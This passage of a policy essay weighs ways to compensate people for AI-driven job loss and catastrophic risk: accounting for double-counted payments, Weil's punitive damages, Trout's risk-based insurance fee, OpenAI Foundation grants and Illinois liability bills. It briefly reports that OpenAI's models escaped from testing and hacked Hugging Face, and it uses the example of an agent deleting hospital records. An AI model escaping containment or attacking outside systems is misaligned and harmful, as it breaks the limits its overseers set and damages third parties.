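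Knowing that a project has two purposes isn't enough to decide how much of its funding to count towards each. UNCTAD describes €20 million in loans for a pharmaceutical training institute in Morocco. The lender appears to have counted €17.7 million of this as climate finance, although it had marked climate as a secondary aim and published no explanation of how the project related to climate.

UNCTAD suggests that donors keep designing projects that serve both development and climate aims, but split the cost between the two in their accounts. Currently, a donor can count all of a $10 million irrigation scheme as aid and count some of it again as climate finance. Under UNCTAD's proposal, the donor might count $6 million towards development and $4 million towards climate. ODI (2025), a British think tank, adds a country's aid target to its fair share of the climate target and compares the country's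 total giving with the sum. Donors can then fund any mix of the two, but can't use the same money to meet both targets.

Both methods would work for Ruth, who in the earlier example needed $20,000 a year for her lost pay and $2,550 for the risk. A payment of $12,000 covers 53% of the total, whatever the developer calls it. If the developer said it had replaced 60% of her lost pay and also paid for the risk in full, it would be counting $2,550 twice.

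### Where the comparison with AI payments fails

The tort rules and the climate accounts both depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A court has to estimate the pain the ear patient would have suffered without the operation, and Hattle has to choose how much aid a country already owed. For a basic income, the comparison is with the support Ruth would have received if AI posed no danger. If Congress had already voted to pay everyone $12,000 because of job losses, a developer would add nothing by later describing that money as payment for the risk, but it would add something by paying her another $2,550 of its own.

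A court decides what to subtract only after finding that the defendant wronged someone, and it normally has an actual injury to value. Hattle could hold rich countries to a convention they had signed and a sum they had named. Ruth can't do the same, because no judgment or treaty makes AI developers liable for exposing people to catastrophic risk, and nobody has agreed on how much they would owe or what they owe already. The earlier table shows that the two claims differ in who holds them and when they end, but that doesn't prove that either is a debt. Anyone who accuses a developer of using one payment for two debts must first persuade people that the second debt exists.

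Even the climate critics rely partly on a promise, the 0.7% target, that some countries, including the United States and Switzerland, never made. Those countries may deserve criticism for giving too little, but failing Hattle's strong test doesn't show that their accounting is false. The problem is harder with AI because people disagree about how much Ruth should get for her lost job and whether she should get anything for the risk. A developer could choose a low figure for the job loss and call everything above it payment for the risk.

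The rich countries promised $100 billion without settling what would count or what they would measure it against. Once they began reporting, each had a reason to prefer the definition that made its own record look best. Legislators who want an AI dividend could avoid some of this by writing into the law how much of it is for lost work and how much, if any, is for the risk. That would be easier before the first payment than ten years later, when the developers would have a record to defend.

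## Duties and payments aimed at the risk itself

A law that set aside $3,000 a year for the risk would still leave Ruth in danger. Legislators might do more for her by charging developers in a way that rewards caution, or by requiring them to spend money on safety. To judge any such measure, we need to know what triggers it, who pays, what determines the amount, and whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

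### Collecting after a smaller accident

A developer with $100 billion in assets can't pay for $10 trillion of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit for the other $9.9 trillion gives it no reason to be careful. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would have courts charge developers for that risk before a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that its developer can pay for, a court would add punitive damages, beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer also risked.

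In a hypothetical example with invented figures, running a system for a year brings a one in ten chance of an accident that does $50 million of harm and a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so its expected cost is $100 million a year. Under ordinary liability rules, the developer expects to pay $5 million a year for accidents but only about $1 million for the catastrophe, because it would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion. It would therefore turn down a $60 million safety measure that removed both dangers. If courts added $1 billion to the award for each accident, the developer would expect to pay another $100 million a year and would buy the measure.

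A simplified formula for the extra award is

A = r × q × H / a,

where q is the chance of the catastrophe, H is the harm it would do, and a is the chance of the smaller accident. The factor r, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two are connected. Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's records because somebody had mislabelled a button, relabelling the button would do nothing about catastrophes, and r would be 0. If better containment would have prevented the accident and also removed a fifth of the catastrophic risk, r would be 0.2 and the extra award $200 million.

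A real incident suggests where courts might use such a rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers would also need to stop a far more dangerous system from escaping a test, which would be a good reason to charge OpenAI more than the cost of repairing the damage.

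Weil concedes that firms might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. Suppose the developer cut the yearly chance of an accident from one in ten to one in 100 but left Ruth in as much danger from a catastrophe as before. If courts kept the award at $1 billion, the developer's expected punitive bill would fall from $100 million a year to $10 million. The formula would keep the expected bill at $100 million by raising the award to $10 billion, but only if courts noticed that accidents had become less likely while the catastrophe had not. To address this, Weil would give the connection between the two risks heavy weight in the formula, which helps only if juries can estimate that connection.

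Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that they can. He also objects that nobody has used punitive damages this way, that US constitutional due process may forbid it, and that smaller accidents clearly linked to the uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Developers might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than good safety research. The estimation problem seems the most serious to me. A jury that put the chance of the catastrophe at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000 would award $10 billion instead of $1 billion, and experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

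Punitive damages are only part of Weil's plan. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he points out that people who use dynamite or keep tigers must pay for injuries they cause even if they took reasonable care. He would apply this rule, called strict liability, to the most advanced AI. He also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him. Insurers would charge for the risk before anything went wrong. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem.

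Ruth would probably receive none of the extra $1 billion, because punitive damages usually go to the injured person who sued. In a decade without accidents, developers would pay no punitive damages. Weil's rule could still make her safer, but it would do little to compensate her for the danger she had already faced.

### Charging developers for government insurance

Trout proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. The government would promise to cover claims from AI disasters that private insurers can't cover. In return, every developer that trained a model above a certain threshold of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk.

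The US nuclear industry offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies fund pools that pay claims once a plant's own insurance runs out. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land (2026). The government also indemnified some plants itself and charged each a fee proportional to the plant's maximum power output. Trout objects that an operator paid the same fee however carefully it ran the plant. It could lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant.

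To avoid repeating this, Trout would set the AI fee from a regular survey of independent experts, insurers, public agencies and the developers themselves. A government agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, and the respondents would estimate how likely it was. They would also predict each other's answers, and an answer would earn more money if it was more common than people had predicted. For example, if 40% of respondents put the risk above 1%, but on average they had predicted that only 25% would, the people who gave that answer would earn more. This method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, makes honesty a respondent's best strategy as long as she expects most of the others to be honest too.

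Developers have a reason to say the risk is low, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when the government calculates that developer's fee, and fining firms that collude. He also recommends that the fee depend on computing power. If it depended only on that, developers with training runs of the same size would pay the same regardless of how careful they were, which is also the problem with the nuclear fees. The scheme therefore needs a separate risk estimate for each developer, which Trout mentions but doesn't explain in detail.

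This scheme would work better than Weil's in the quiet decade, because developers would pay even if no accident happened. But a fee for each training run wouldn't exactly match Ruth's exposure to the risk. A developer might pay the fee once, then run the model for five years, and she would be in danger the whole time.

The government's promise to pay claims would also be worthless after an existential catastrophe, as Trout admits. For those risks the fee is a tax on danger, a description he accepts. If the government set the tax at the full price of the risk, it could amount to a ban. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, a training run with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone would carry a fee of $80 trillion. If the chance were one in ten million, the fee would be $8 billion, which a few companies might be able to pay. An agency that thought $80 trillion was absurd might choose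 a fee developers could afford, but it would then be letting them endanger people for less than the full price of the risk.

Weil has a different worry about copying the nuclear model. He told Politico, in remarks repeated by PPC Land, that scientists broadly understand which rules prevent nuclear accidents but don't yet agree on the equivalent rules for AI. He thinks that if the government covered the most extreme risks without regulating AI as it regulates nuclear power, it would in effect give up on reducing them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, favours requiring developers to buy insurance, because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are.

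Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more supporters, using a method called quadratic financing. A project's total funding equals

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, with the government adding $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The method rewards research that several firms find useful, since each would otherwise hope that its rivals paid for it.

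Developers would pay for endangering Ruth and then get the money back, which she might object to. But a careless developer would still pay more in fees than a careful one, and research that made every system safer would also protect her brother and the girl in Azerbaijan. A lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe helps everyone, including people missing from a government's list of cash recipients, and no one has to decide how much each person should get.

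### Counting safety spending as repayment

A developer could argue that it already does this voluntarily. The largest pledge considered here comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning helping society withstand the risks of AI. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That money would also have to cover jobs and community programmes.

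The Foundation had awarded much less by the middle of the year. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* around the start of June that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants. He said they would address engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The Foundation had also announced $100 million for life sciences. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records grants of $40.5 million to 208 American community groups in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later. Those grants may well do good, but they are meant to strengthen communities and spread the opportunities of AI, not to prevent a catastrophe.

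The $25 billion is for "the years ahead", so the difference between it and the $130 million is not a broken promise. But neither Taylor nor Zaremba divides the $25 billion between resilience and disease research, so nobody can yet tell how much will go towards reducing the risk. The Foundation is also new to giving on this scale. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that the non-profit's expenses were $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019.

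Even $130 million could be very well spent. At $10 million a life, it is worth spending if it saves 13 people on average. Grants would do that if they lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about one in 600 million.

Some of this spending is also more plausible than a basic income as compensation for the risk. Zaremba wants to pay for protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical treatments that could limit an engineered epidemic. These would protect Ruth's health, which the developer endangered, so they would come closer to passing the same-interest test that courts use.

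But buying better ropes only reduces the hazard pay a roofing firm should offer next year; it doesn't compensate the roofers for last year's danger. In the same way, safety spending can lower what a developer will owe Ruth in future, but it doesn't pay her for the danger she has already faced. The Foundation also chooses how much to give, and nothing in these pledges would make it spend more if OpenAI's systems became twice as dangerous. Zaremba writes that the Foundation handles the economic effects of AI in a separate programme because the economic transition is so large. The Foundation therefore already budgets separately for jobs and for catastrophe, though it doesn't describe either budget as a debt.

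### OpenAI and the Illinois liability shield

In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have reduced what developers pay for a catastrophe. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on February 4. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that an AI model causes or materially enables. The harm must result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

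The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train or more than $100 million in computing costs. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it met three conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- it published a transparency report when it released the model.

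A developer could skip both documents if it didn't foresee that a new model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a US federal agency test its models. The whole law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

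The first condition does not mention ordinary carelessness. If a careless developer's model killed 99 people, their families could sue for negligence, but the families of 100 people could not if the deaths occurred in one of the ways the bill covers and the developer had published its documents and followed its protocol. The bill would therefore have let developers pay nothing for many of the largest dangers, for which Weil wants them to pay extra.

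Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill in April. She argued that a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" could cause friction without making anyone much safer, and that state laws work best when they lead towards a common federal system. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (statement reproduced in Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

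Munis (2026) collected the objections in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, said that courts don't usually consider a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil thought developers would get nearly complete protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Even Cunningham told Politico that sweeping liability relief was "highly unlikely" to survive the legislature.

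Wired reported the testimony on April 9, three days after OpenAI published its paper proposing a public wealth fund. A company can therefore propose to share the gains from AI while supporting a bill that would excuse it from paying for many catastrophes. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI offered the fund in return for protection from lawsuits, especially as Cunningham had filed the bill two months earlier. If both the fund and the bill had become law and Ruth lived in Illinois, she might have received a dividend when the fund did well, but lost much of her right to sue if a careless developer's system injured her along with a hundred others.

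OpenAI changed its position in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published part of Niedermeyer's written testimony, in which she said that OpenAI did not support the liability shield. She explained that the company had backed the bill as a step towards national standards and had been "silent" about the shield, which some people took as an endorsement. Her explanation fits what she said in April about a federal system. But people had good reason to think OpenAI endorsed the shield, since it was the bill's main provision and Cunningham had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

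The bill never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and BillTrack50 (2026) listed no further action in July. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to write a safety framework, follow it, and let outside auditors check that they do. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). In August, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had once opposed.

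These are better signs of what OpenAI now supports than its April testimony. An audit can make Ruth safer without paying her anything, and it could provide some of the evidence needed for Trout's fee or Weil's punitive damages.

### Whether one levy can fill two accounts

Alex Bores's AI Dividend would raise money for both of Ruth's problems through a tax on AI use and public stakes in AI firms. He told Semafor that the programme would pay Americans directly, help workers move into new jobs and invest in "public capacity to govern AI safely". This investment might fund inspectors, testing laboratories and engineers who could check developers' claims.

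The table compares it with the other measures.

| Measure | What triggers payment | Who pays | What sets the amount | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | A smaller accident linked to a larger danger | The developer or its insurer | A court's estimate of the larger danger | Rewards caution if the estimate is sound |
| Trout's insurance fee | Each large training run | The developer | Experts' estimates of the risk | Rewards caution and funds research |
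| OpenAI Foundation grants | The Foundation's own decision | The Foundation | What it chooses to give | Depends on the projects |
| Safety spending in the AI Dividend | AI use and returns on public shares | AI firms, their customers and perhaps taxpayers | Tax revenue and investment returns | Depends on how well the government uses it |

A government can pay for income support and safety out of the same tax. If a levy raised $100 billion, Congress could put $90 billion into income support and $10 billion into safety without counting any dollar twice. The $10 billion would reduce the danger, but it would not compensate Ruth for her exposure to it. Congress would have to send her a separate amount for that.

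The levy is less suitable as a charge for risk. The maker of a harmless payroll program with millions of users would owe a lot of tax, while a developer testing a dangerous model in its own laboratory might owe none if the tax applied only to sales. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they hacked Hugging Face. A tax on use would therefore need a second charge that rose with the danger. Suppose a developer sold $40 billion of AI services a year. A 5% tax would raise $2 billion for the dividend. A separate risk charge, which could appear on the same bill, might be $100 million if auditors put the chance of a catastrophe that killed a million people at one in 100,000, and $1 billion if they put it at one in 10,000.

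Bores doesn't say whether safety spending would start only under the same economic conditions as the payments. If so, the government might have no inspectors in a year when AI was dangerous but few people had lost their jobs.

A shared source of money could also give the government a reason to be lenient. If it owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and delaying a risky model cut the firm's value by 5%, the public would lose $5 billion. Tax revenue would probably fall too, and people who relied on the dividend might press the regulator to allow the release. But the government could also use its shareholder votes to demand more caution. It would still be safer to fix the inspectors' budget several years ahead, so that they wouldn't lose funding by stopping a dangerous model.
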